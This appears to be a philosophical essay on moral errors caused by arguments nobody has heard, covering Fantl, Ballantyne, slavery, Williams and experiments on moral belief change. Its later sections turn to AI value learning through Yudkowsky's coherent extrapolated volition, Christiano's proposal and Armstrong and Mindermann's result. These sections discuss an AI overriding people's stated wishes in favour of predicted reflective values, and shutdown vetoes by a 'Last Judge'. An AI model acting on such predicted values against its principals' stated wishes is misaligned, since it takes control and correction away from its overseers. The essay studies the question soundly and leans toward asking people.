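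In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl goes further. He argues that you can know something, meet an argument against it that seems flawless to you, keep your belief, and still know it. He claims this only for some arguments, and thinks amateurs can often retain their knowledge in this way more easily than experts can. Amateurs should expect to miss the flaws in a technical argument, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there are none.

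Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sound argument seems flawless to both an expert and an amateur 95 per cent of the time. An unsound one seems flawless to the expert 10 per cent of the time and to the amateur 80 per cent of the time. Both start out giving a particular argument a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and neither can find a flaw in it. The expert should now raise that estimate to about 33 per cent, but the amateur only to about 6 per cent. Fantl goes further, holding that people who dismiss such an argument sometimes needn't lower their confidence at all. He also thinks that the mere feeling that something is obvious can sometimes give people knowledge of it.

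Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that you can read an article by scientists in the pay of the tobacco industry, fail to find the flaw, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks this is because you know what most experts believe and why these authors might be biased. An amateur's sense of what is obvious about a specialised subject is based on little of the evidence, so even when it is correct, that may be luck. Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that they would have had to change their mind, at least a little, if they had done the work to become an expert, and who can therefore take little comfort in not having done it.

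His last worry is about using Fantl's principles as advice. They protect people who know something, but people don't always know whether they do, and on controversial subjects that is often what is in dispute.

That worry is especially serious for moral arguments. If Bob knows that he must save the child, then on Fantl's view he may dismiss the whole twenty-step argument to the contrary. But a slaveholder in 1800 might have found it just as obvious that slavery was permissible. Fantl can say that the slaveholder didn't know this, because it was false, and so wasn't entitled to dismiss the arguments against it, but the slaveholder would have thought that he did know it.

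Reasons like Ballantyne's for dismissing the tobacco article are also harder to find in ethics. Moral philosophers agree on much less than cancer researchers do, and the order in which they hear cases can sway them too. Looking for bias still helps if people also look for it in themselves. A slaveholder who noticed that he profited from believing slavery was permissible would have had good reason to distrust his sense that this was obvious.

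Ballantyne tentatively suggests that being open-minded means being willing to keep thinking about an argument, with no commitment about whether it will persuade you. Fantl replies in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that it means being willing to change your mind. Ballantyne's version works well for Bob, because he can pull the child out of the water and keep looking for the flaw afterwards. It helps Giovanni less, because he isn't sending any money while he is still thinking about the distant child.

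## How much moral error comes from unfound arguments

Unlike a slaveholder who heard an argument against slavery and dismissed it, Cindy had never come across the case of the twenty tormented people. Hearing it would probably have made her drop her rule. Someone can hold a false moral rule for any of three reasons.

- Nobody has made the argument against it. Bob was in this position before Thomson thought of the violinist.
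- Somebody has made the argument, but the person hasn't met it. Larry D'Anna called the abortion debate purely factual before he had read the strongest arguments against abortion.
- The person has met the argument and rejected it, as Caligula could reject Gewirth's proof.

A moral error is a failure of search only when nobody has made the argument against it or too few people have heard that argument. In the first case somebody has to invent the argument, while in the second it only needs to reach more people. If people have already rejected a good argument, looking for another may not help.

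Some cases are harder to classify. A slaveholder who refused to open an abolitionist pamphlet hadn't met its argument, but reading it aloud to him probably wouldn't have changed his mind. Other people reject an argument after hearing only a garbled version of it. It's better to ask whether the person would give up the rule if they heard the argument clearly and thought about it properly. If so, a failure of search explains the error; otherwise, something else must explain at least part of it.

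### Slavery

Slavery is Yudkowsky's standard example of moral error. In *The Meaning of Right*, he wrote, "Somehow, slaves' lives went from having no value to having value." He guessed that in the earliest times nobody argued that slaves were better off enslaved, and that anyone who did would have seemed crazy. His "somehow" leaves open whether a new argument caused the change.

The Greeks had an argument against slavery by the fourth century BC. Aristotle reports that some people considered slavery unjust because it rested on force, and thought that only convention made one person a slave and another free. He disagreed, and held that some people are slaves by nature. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire more than two thousand years later, in the 1830s, and the United States abolished it in 1865.

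The basic objection can't have been hard to find, either. Enslaved people have run away and rebelled throughout history, and anyone who saw a slave being whipped could tell that the slave hated it. It's a short step from resisting your own enslavement to objecting to slavery in general, though many freed slaves in ancient Rome didn't take it and went on to own slaves.

Unheard arguments may have mattered more. A Bristol shopkeeper who sold sugar in 1750 may never have heard a developed case against the slave trade, and abolitionists later presented one to many such people. Slaveholders in the American South in the 1850s, however, knew the arguments well enough to publish replies to them.

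Even where people heard the arguments, it is unclear how much they contributed to abolition. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think reasoning played a large part. On their theory, people who form more accurate beliefs about another group notice that they are treating similar cases differently, then revise whichever judgement they find harder to defend. Giovanni would do the same if he thought about the suit and the distant child together. Kumar and Campbell count abolition among the changes their theory explains.

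Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that nobody has the evidence to say so. To know that better information led people to condemn slavery, one would have to show that the people who became better informed were the same people who came to condemn it. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 30 learn what happens on slave ships and 30 turn against slavery. These could be the same 30 people, or two groups with nobody in common.

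People may also have looked for facts about slavery, or made speeches against it, because they had already changed their minds. Or something else, such as growing prosperity or pressure to conform, may have both changed their minds and prompted the fact-finding and speeches. Rehren and Blunden compare this to finding more lung cancer among people who keep their phones in a breast pocket. The phones may be harmless if those people keep them there because their other pockets are full of cigarettes.

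Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, which is weaker than saying that it doesn't. They also consider only cases in which large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. An argument could persuade a few people, whose view then spreads through law, prestige or conformity. That is a serious possibility for slavery, since a few hundred members of the British Parliament could abolish it without convincing the slaveholders. Persuasion wasn't enough in the United States, where abolition came through a civil war, or in Haiti, where it came through a revolt by the slaves themselves.

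So slavery is a poor example of a moral error caused by an argument nobody had made. Cindy's rule about average welfare is a much better example, although the rule has never harmed anyone.

### Mistakes we may be making now

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He assumes that moral realism is true and gives two arguments.

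One of Williams's arguments is from history. Almost every other society has had horrific moral blind spots, and he suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans crucified people and owned slaves, but considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to see them as common sense, and he doubts that it is so special.

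The argument works whether or not today's values are right, so it isn't circular, even though it judges past societies by those values and then casts doubt on them. If each of ten societies contradicts all the others about whom people may enslave, torture or kill, a realist has to say that at least nine of them are wrong about something, and ours may be one of those. The argument gives less reason to think that our remaining errors are as bad as slavery, since a society may correct its worst mistakes first.

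Williams's other argument is that small risks of error add up. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident in each of fifteen independent claims, such as that legal abortion isn't a moral catastrophe, or that American prison policy isn't. The chance that you are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so you are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

As with the steps of a long argument, the result changes if the possible errors aren't independent. The chance of at least one error is 5 per cent if the fifteen claims can only be wrong all together, and 75 per cent if no two can be wrong at once. Williams thinks many of the possible errors exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

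He gives numbers for some of his examples. At least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the same rate as Britain, Canada or Mexico. More than 800,000 American couples a year divorce after promising to stay together for life, which would be a catastrophe if breaking a solemn promise were about as bad as harming someone. If the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, and pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, then killing 100 million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people a year.

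Philosophers have already made the arguments behind most of these examples, and Williams cites many of them. Peter Singer, for instance, published his case for helping the distant poor in 1972. If one of these practices is a catastrophe, most people either haven't heard the argument against it or have rejected it.

Williams allows for mistakes about issues that nobody has raised. He gives an example that his readers have probably never considered, in which the two halves of each human brain contain separate minds and one has to obey the other. In the worst case, America would have 300 million unnoticed slaves. But even this example builds on a 1971 philosophy article. Nobody can list the arguments that nobody has thought of, so we can't use a list like Williams's to estimate how common they are.

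He recommends that societies treat intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, save resources, and stay flexible so they can change course quickly once they find their mistake. More research will help most if the obstacle is an argument no one has made yet. Savings and flexibility could help whatever the obstacle is, because people may give up a harmful practice more readily when they can afford to.

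### Objections nobody has thought of

In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Moti Mizrahi claims that past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to theories that seemed defensible at the time. He infers that present philosophers are probably missing serious objections to their own theories, so we probably shouldn't believe those theories. He adapts this from Kyle Stanford's argument that past scientists typically failed to think of other theories that fitted their evidence equally well.

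The length of time before an objection appeared varies a great deal in his examples. John Locke answered Robert Filmer's defence of the divine right of kings within about ten years of its publication. Jeremy Bentham published his version of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake, in 1789, and the objection that Mizrahi cites came from Robert Nozick in 1974. (Philosophers since Plato had already objected to hedonism on other grounds.)

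Examples like these can show that philosophers sometimes miss serious objections, but not that they typically do. In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi criticises a well-known list of twelve failed scientific theories because its compiler picked them to make a point instead of sampling at random. His own lists have the same fault. He chose all fourteen theories because each had met a serious objection, and only three of them concern morality or politics.

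Some of them aren't even good examples of a missed objection. Plato put a famous objection to his theory of Forms into the same dialogue that Mizrahi cites for the theory. B. F. Skinner had already considered and rejected Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on behaviourism by 1974, when the work that Mizrahi cites appeared.

Mizrahi also claims that answering objections gives a theory no support, because there is always another objection that nobody has thought of. He compares this to drawing from an urn with one red ball and 100 blue ones. If you draw a blue ball and replace it with another blue ball, your chance of drawing the red one next time is unchanged. But the comparison assumes that every theory faces an endless supply of serious objections, which would be a reason to doubt every theory before anyone looked for objections to it.

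Suppose instead that a moral rule is equally likely to be true or false. If it is false, each attempt to refute it has a 30 per cent chance of success, and if it is true, every attempt fails. After five people have tried and failed to refute it, the chance that the rule is true rises from 50 to about 86 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the increase would be smaller if all five looked in the same places, for example by testing Cindy's rule only on populations with positive averages. Still, a rule that has survived varied attempts at refutation deserves more confidence than one that nobody has tested.

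Mizrahi later narrowed his conclusion to say that we shouldn't believe philosophical theories insofar as they seem defensible partly because nobody has thought of the serious objections. The narrower claim is easier to accept but harder to use, since nobody can tell which theories it applies to. His argument is also philosophy, so it gives us a reason to doubt its own conclusion. Mizrahi raises the same objection against philosophers who use Stanford's argument to cast doubt on science.

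### Critics who never existed

In a talk that Pigliucci (2012) describes in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, Ballantyne asks about philosophers who could have existed but don't. Many people who chose other professions could have gone into philosophy, and some philosophers died young. Ballantyne thinks that if a group of these missing philosophers had examined your best argument for some claim, they would very likely have given you a defeater, a consideration that removes your justification for believing the claim. For example, if Thomson had become a lawyer, Bob might never have had a reason to doubt his rule.

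Ballantyne concludes that we should be less confident in controversial beliefs unless we have some reason to discount these missing critics, according to a review of his later book, *Knowing Our Limits*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the talk, he considered several possible reasons. Philosophers who shared your methods might agree with you, but he doubted that shared methods guarantee agreement. The missing philosophers might also cancel each other out, with some attacking your view and others defending it. He replied that this is like having two conflicting sources, which presumably gives you a reason to suspend judgement.

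Pigliucci admired the ingenuity of this but asked, "so what?" He argued that nobody can consult the missing philosophers, since they don't exist, so we can only answer the objections that real people raise. One of his readers asked why wondering about a philosopher who might have found a counterargument was any better than wondering whether a counterargument exists.

Thinking about who was missing from philosophy does help, because for most of history universities and academies shut out slaves, women and the poor, who had the strongest reasons to look for arguments against the rules that oppressed them. Anyone assessing an old moral rule can ask who had the chance to criticise it. If only the people who benefited from a rule examined it, its survival is weak evidence that it is right.

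Ballantyne has also written about evidence that exists but you haven't seen. In one example, a man who thought carefully about economics fifteen years ago searches online and finds hundreds of newer articles, some of which challenge his views. Ballantyne argues that if you have very likely overlooked a defeater, that fact is itself a defeater. He also argues that people have seldom seen a fair sample of the evidence, meaning one chosen so that every possible sample of that size was equally likely.

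A critic of these arguments replies that a belief can be reasonable even if the person holding it has seen little of the evidence. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung disease have read almost none of the research, but they have no reason to expect the rest of it to prove them wrong. A fair sample isn't even desirable, since you would learn more about free will from a dozen classic articles that specialists on both sides recommend than from a dozen picked at random.

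The same critic thinks a narrower worry is justified. If you learn that competent people have evidence you haven't seen, and that they think it refutes your view, you can no longer take your view for granted. For example, a teenager who became a behaviourist by reading Skinner should stop being sure after hearing that Chomsky wrote a refutation, even if they don't know what it says.

Bob should likewise be less sure of his rule if he hears that Thomson has published a well-regarded argument against his reasoning, at least until he has read it. But the critic's point covers only arguments that someone has made and Bob hasn't heard. He can't learn that a competent person has an argument if nobody has made it, so he would need a different reason to worry about unmade arguments, such as Ballantyne's missing philosophers or Mizrahi's history.

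Evidence you don't have might also prevent you from knowing something, even when your belief is true. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg discusses thought experiments from 1973 in which Gilbert Harman tried to show this. Other philosophers have used them to argue that such evidence can also make your belief unjustified, but Goldberg says Harman would have rejected that conclusion. On Harman's view, a person could be fully justified in believing a true moral rule and still not know it, because of a misleading argument they had never heard.

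### What happens when people hear the argument

Researchers can test how much an unheard argument matters by presenting it to people and seeing whether they change their minds. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) did this with the rule that in life-or-death situations you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with this rule, but most also think it would be wrong to cut up one patient and use the organs to save five others, which the rule seems to require.

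The researchers recruited 195 people online and had them judge six short stories. One group read the transplant story last, while the control group never saw it. Everyone then marked how far they agreed with the rule on a slider, scored from 0 to 100. The researchers asked them to return about six hours later, and 67 did.

The people who had read about the transplant agreed less with the rule, though nobody had told them that the story conflicted with it. Among those who came back, the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after six hours. Psychologists would call both gaps medium to large.

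A second experiment started with 373 people and ended with 117. A randomly chosen person from the control group would have rated the rule higher than a randomly chosen person from the story group about 82 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent after the delay. With no effect, the figure would have been 50 per cent. Among participants who gave no rating until the later session, it was 67 per cent, so the story seems to have weakened belief in the rule even when nobody asked about it straight away.

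This is the best experimental evidence that a single case can change ordinary people's moral views, as the case of the twenty tormented people would change Cindy's. But about two-thirds of the participants dropped out of each experiment, and the same team ran both. The researchers didn't measure anyone's opinion before the story, so they inferred the change by comparing groups. They acknowledge that some participants may have agreed with the rule without realising that "whatever means necessary" could include killing an innocent person. In that case, the story may have shown them what the rule meant instead of changing their values.

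For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video.

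In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the lesson with 730 students, half of whom also watched graphic footage from factory farms. They compared the campus purchases of 113 of these students with those of 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. They also describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and health. The table gives the share of campus food purchases containing meat among the students who had the lesson.

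| Study | Purchases counted | Before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020 | All | 28% | 25% |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020 | $4.99 or more | 52% | 45% |
| Jalil and colleagues | Lunch and dinner | 58% | 54% |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023 | All | 30% | 23% |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023 | $4.99 or more | 51% | 42% |

Purchases by students who didn't have the lesson stayed about the same in all three studies. Jalil and colleagues followed their students for an academic year and found that meat purchases slowly returned to roughly their old level.

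Opinions changed more than purchases did. In the 2023 study, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. If no student stopped agreeing, about 27 per cent (17 of 63) of those who hadn't agreed before the lesson came to agree.

If Rachels is right about factory farming, this gives a rough estimate of how much of the students' error came from not having heard the argument. One article and one discussion were enough to change the minds of about a quarter of those who were wrong. The rest had heard the argument and still didn't accept it, though some might have with more time. The estimate is probably too high for arguments alone, because the students may also have learned facts about factory farms. If Rachels is wrong, the lesson led some students into error.

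A longer course had a smaller effect on each question. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) surveyed 137 students at the start and end of an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, along with 62 students who didn't take it. The students rated the morality of actions such as eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, those who took the course changed each rating by about a quarter of a point more than the others did.

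The students also said that by the end they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition. But only the fall in reliance on intuition was associated with changes of view. Students who deliberated more became more confident. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments on both sides had given students reasons to distrust their first reactions. However, students chose whether to take the course, and people aren't always good judges of what their opinions are based on.

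Simply getting people to reflect seems to do little to change their moral judgements. In a 2012 experiment, people who had first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a database of repeated experiments, lists two failed attempts to reproduce this result. Rehren and Blunden cite a review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection had no significant effect on moral judgements.

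These results fit together if people need a particular argument or case, not just more thought. Most people who agree with the rule about saving the most lives wouldn't think of the transplant case by reflecting for a few more minutes, but they respond to it once somebody describes it. Small changes might also add up over the years. Rehren and Blunden allow for this, but point out that people would have to reason about the same issue often and the changes would have to last. They add that nobody has the long-term data to tell whether this happens.

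### Other sources of false rules

Most of the students who disagreed with Rachels before the lesson still didn't agree with him afterwards. Self-interest may partly explain this, since accepting his conclusion would have meant giving up food they enjoyed. Some may also have had a good objection.

Lack of sympathy is another possible cause. A person might know that an animal or a slave is suffering and not care, and then there is no shared premise to argue from. But if this had been the main obstacle for the students, the graphic footage should have helped. Students who saw it were no more likely than those who didn't to call factory-farmed meat unethical or to pledge to avoid it for 24 hours, though the film may have had a larger effect on what they bought. One film is a weak test, and the result may not apply to people who lack sympathy for slaves or foreigners.

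The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt has proposed a more general explanation. On his view, people mostly reach moral judgements by quick intuition and think of reasons for them afterwards. If so, Bob first felt that abortion was wrong and then chose a rule about the right to life that fitted this feeling, and if Thomson refuted that rule, Bob could choose another.

The results at Princeton support this only in part. The link between losing trust in intuition and changing one's mind was strongest among students who had relied on intuition heavily. Oktar and colleagues argue that, on a strict version of Haidt's view, the students who relied on it least should have changed most. The results also don't fit a strict belief in deliberation, since more deliberation didn't predict a change of view.

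Haidt's explanation is also compatible with much of what Yudkowsky claimed. Thomson's argument works mainly by giving people a new intuition, about the violinist, that conflicts with one they already had. Someone who judges entirely by intuition can still lack the right intuition until somebody thinks of the case that would produce it. Haidt's view is more of a problem for long chains of reasoning like Gewirth's, which depend on people accepting whatever conclusion follows from the premises.

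Some false rules may have a much simpler cause than unfound arguments. Lerner and Leslie (2013) cite evidence that people often accept false statements about whole classes of things, such as "all ducks lay eggs", even though they know male ducks don't. People seem to hear the statement as "ducks lay eggs", which is true as an everyday generalisation.

Moral rules could go wrong in the same way. "Lying is wrong" is a reasonable generalisation, and a person may slide from it to "all lies are wrong" without thinking about surprise parties. To correct this, they only need a reminder of something they already know, not a new argument. Lerner and Leslie conclude that when a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, we shouldn't favour the principle by default. That advice would lead Bob to trust his reaction to the violinist.

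Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, go further. They think that morality doesn't depend on rules without exceptions, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. For example, the fact that an act would give somebody pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure in someone's pain seems to make the torture worse.

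If exceptionless moral rules are all false, then Yudkowsky was right that people hold false general rules, but for a reason he didn't intend. Every such rule would have a counterexample, whether or not anybody had found it, including any that Cindy adopted to replace her old one. Her false rule might also matter less than it seems to, because she already thought it would be terrible to create ten tormented people. As long as she acted on that judgement, the rule would do no harm. It would become dangerous if she trusted it over that judgement, or if a government used it to decide which lives to create.

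## Separating stated values from values endorsed on reflection

A government that wanted to act on Cindy's values would have to choose between the rule she states and her judgement about the tormented people. Anyone who acts for somebody else can face this kind of choice. The choice is usually easy, as with the friend who asked for orange juice when there was only lemonade.

Bringing the friend lemonade carries little risk. The friend still wants a cold drink, so you are correcting only a belief about how to get one. The friend will probably agree as soon as you explain, and if you are wrong, you have wasted only a glass of lemonade.

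Suppose it is 1970, and Bob gives a friend a $50 cheque to post to a campaign against abortion. If the friend learns that the campaign has moved and writes the new address on the envelope, this is like bringing the lemonade. But suppose the friend thinks of the violinist example on the way to the postbox, a year before Thomson publishes it, and feels fairly sure that Bob would want his money back if he heard it.

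Keeping the cheque would mean overriding Bob. He has said what he thinks is wrong and what he wants to do about it, and the friend's only evidence against this is a prediction of how he would react to the argument. In the new-address case, the friend could say that Bob wanted the campaign to get the money, but here the argument would change Bob's aim. The prediction could also be wrong, since Bob might raise the same objection as Thomson's later critics. And a friend who already favours legal abortion will find it easy to believe that Bob would change his mind.

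The obvious thing to do is ask the person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives much the same advice for dealings between people. He thinks you shouldn't act on a guess about what your friends would want unless they would readily agree with it, because people guess badly and are too keen to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks you should accept their answer. He allows a few exceptions, such as parents dealing with children.

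### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should aim at. He thought the rule for friends would be dangerous for such an AI to follow. He imagined his character Fred owning a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky thought giving Fred this genie would be little better than shooting him. He proposed that the AI should instead serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree in wanting if they were improved in four ways.

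- *Knowing more.* Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would ask for B if he knew.
- *Thinking faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more cleverly under this heading.
- *Being more the people they wish they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier plan.
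- *Having grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds, so the AI shouldn't predict what each person would think alone in a padded cell.

Unfound arguments are mainly relevant to the second and fourth directions. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know "the search space of arguments which move me", four years before he used the same phrase about Bob. He wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find present customs that people would one day see as they now see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

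He also classified these predictions by "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance, the person would agree once they heard the result, as with the lemonade. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before they agreed. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible, as Carlsmith found his galaxy-sized self.

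The AI would make such predictions for everyone and act where they cohere. Strong, settled wishes would count for more than weak or self-contradictory ones, so a muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a clear, strong one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with cheesecake.

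Where people's wishes don't converge, the AI should leave their options open. If the predictions as a whole are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. So if Bob, Sally and everyone like them would still disagree about abortion after all four improvements, the AI would have no instruction to settle the question. It might still have a clear instruction not to create ten tormented people, even if nobody could agree on a rule to replace Cindy's.

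Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules two days after writing them down. He had come to see coherent extrapolated volition as only a starting point, used to find out what system people would really want and then replaced by that system. Strict rules about agreement could make a bad starting point too hard to replace, so he reclassified them as rules humanity might choose later.

That leaves minorities with less protection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after the improvements, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. A reader wanted him to rule this out, but he refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the AI. He thought doing so would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

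To guard against the AI's errors, he suggested a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. But he pointed out that people in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected a better world because of a moral mistake that the AI was supposed to correct. Giving people today a veto could preserve their moral mistakes in the same way.

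### Defining a goal by a long deliberation

Yudkowsky didn't specify how to predict what improved people would want. Paul Christiano (2012) tried to be more exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The title uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of working out what is good instead of a list of good things. The Arbital essay *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea as a formula, in which the value of a possible world *w*, written *U(w)*, is how good you would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action with the highest expected *U*.

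*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a proposal by Christiano for defining an AI's goal, *U*, in two steps. First you make a mathematical model of one human brain. Then you specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good, and *U* is whatever it decides on. This defines *U* even if nobody runs the model, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite although nobody can count them. The hope is that an AI could learn enough about *U* to act on it without computing it in full.

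If the brain were Cindy's, she would have centuries to come across the case of the twenty tormented people, so nobody would need to know in advance which arguments she was missing. If her conclusions depended on the order in which she met the arguments, the definition would still give a definite answer, but only because somebody had chosen the circumstances that fixed the order.

The blog post objects that choices like this bring in hidden value judgments. Someone has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and any of these decisions might change the result. For example, the post's author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. The author also worries that a powerful AI single-mindedly pursuing a slightly wrong *U*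 might do something very different from what the right one would recommend.

Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. A later comment in *What is paul-boxing?*, apparently also by Christiano, recommends a less brittle description, in which you tell the AI to do whatever people want and it works out that it should ask them when the time comes. The AI may ask them in a simulation, but otherwise this is close to phoning Bob.

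### Behaviour fits any set of values

Both proposals begin with a detailed model of a person. But even a model that perfectly predicted everything Bob would do wouldn't show which parts of his behaviour express his values and which are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the person's values by scoring each action in each situation. A planner, p, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases, so π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an AI knows π exactly and has to work out p and R. The table gives five explanations of why Bob wrote his cheque.

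| What Bob values | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Whatever he in fact does | He always does what he values most |
| The opposite of whatever he does | He always does what he values least |
| Nothing | He would act the same way whatever he valued |
| Protecting fetuses | Sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| Letting pregnant women decide | Sensibly, except where a false rule misleads him |

With the details filled in, all five can predict exactly the same behaviour. Any values are compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the person's values and always produce that behaviour.

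Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. In any explanation of Bob's behaviour, applying the planner to the values reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table consist of that description plus a few short instructions, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation will probably be longer, since it also has to separate values from biases.

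Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an alternative of about the same length in which the person has the opposite values and acts against them. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and what counts as reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe the results as only semi-formal.

An AI can't play safe either, because whatever it does, some possible set of values would make its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) at least half of the worst possible. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with choosing between scientific theories. You can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but an AI that thought Bob's values were the opposite of what they are would work against him even while predicting him perfectly.

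Observing Bob more wouldn't help, even if the AI saw how he responds to arguments. Suppose the AI knows that Bob would ask for his money back after hearing about the violinist, and that he would become an egoist after reading Carlsmith's novel. Both facts are part of his policy, but the policy doesn't show which change is a correction and which is a corruption. The tests of legitimate persuasion were meant to distinguish the two, but they all rely on some judgement about which influences are good.

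### Assumptions that could separate value from error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or how people act on them, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation alone. They regard this as an instance of Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

The most common assumption is that people usually choose what they value and make random mistakes. This fails when the mistakes aren't random. If Bob follows the same false rule every time, the AI will mistake the rule for one of his values. Some researchers instead assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and have written programs that infer the biases and preferences together. This works better where it applies, but someone has to decide that impatience is a bias rather than a preference for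 having things soon.

Another approach relies on people's decisions about what to value and how to decide. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational values as those it would reach by making better decisions of this kind while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". One questioner asked how anyone would measure which distortions were unrelated. In the version where Harriet wishes she were more ruthless, this approach could also count her compassion as a distortion.

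Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions. An AI might learn these from what people write. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, observe that language models already capture a good deal of common sense, such as that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone for its owner. Researchers in 2016 had expected such distinctions to be hard to specify. Treating people's shared judgements as a guide to their values is itself a normative assumption, so this doesn't refute the theorem. But the assumption is reasonable, and it makes cases like the lemonade fairly easy.

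Relying on shared judgements about what should change someone's mind is much less useful for unfound arguments. In 1970 people had no shared opinion about whether the violinist argument should change anyone's mind, because nobody had heard it. Shared judgements can also be wrong. In a society that took slavery for granted, people might well have agreed that a slaveholder who freed his slaves out of conscience had gone mad.

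### The case for taking people at their word

If Bob's mistakes are so hard to identify, one could rely on what he says. Yudkowsky noted in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that he and the economist Robin Hanson seemed to disagree about how far to take Bob's word about his own morals when Bob's Christian upbringing distorts his verdict without his knowing it. Yudkowsky didn't explain the disagreement, but presumably Hanson would have given Bob's word more weight.

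It helps to separate stated values from values endorsed on reflection because Bob can correct you if you misreport what he now thinks, but neither of you can check a claim about what he would think after hearing every argument. You may also have your own reasons for believing that claim.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters doubted that a person's morality could imply anything unless it is what they believe it to be, since a clever enough AI could convince them of almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that everyone goes at least a little beyond what people have thought. Most people would disapprove of your shooting them, for example, even if the idea had never crossed their minds. This is a fair answer to the commenter's strict view, but it justifies only short steps, like the one from orange juice to lemonade.

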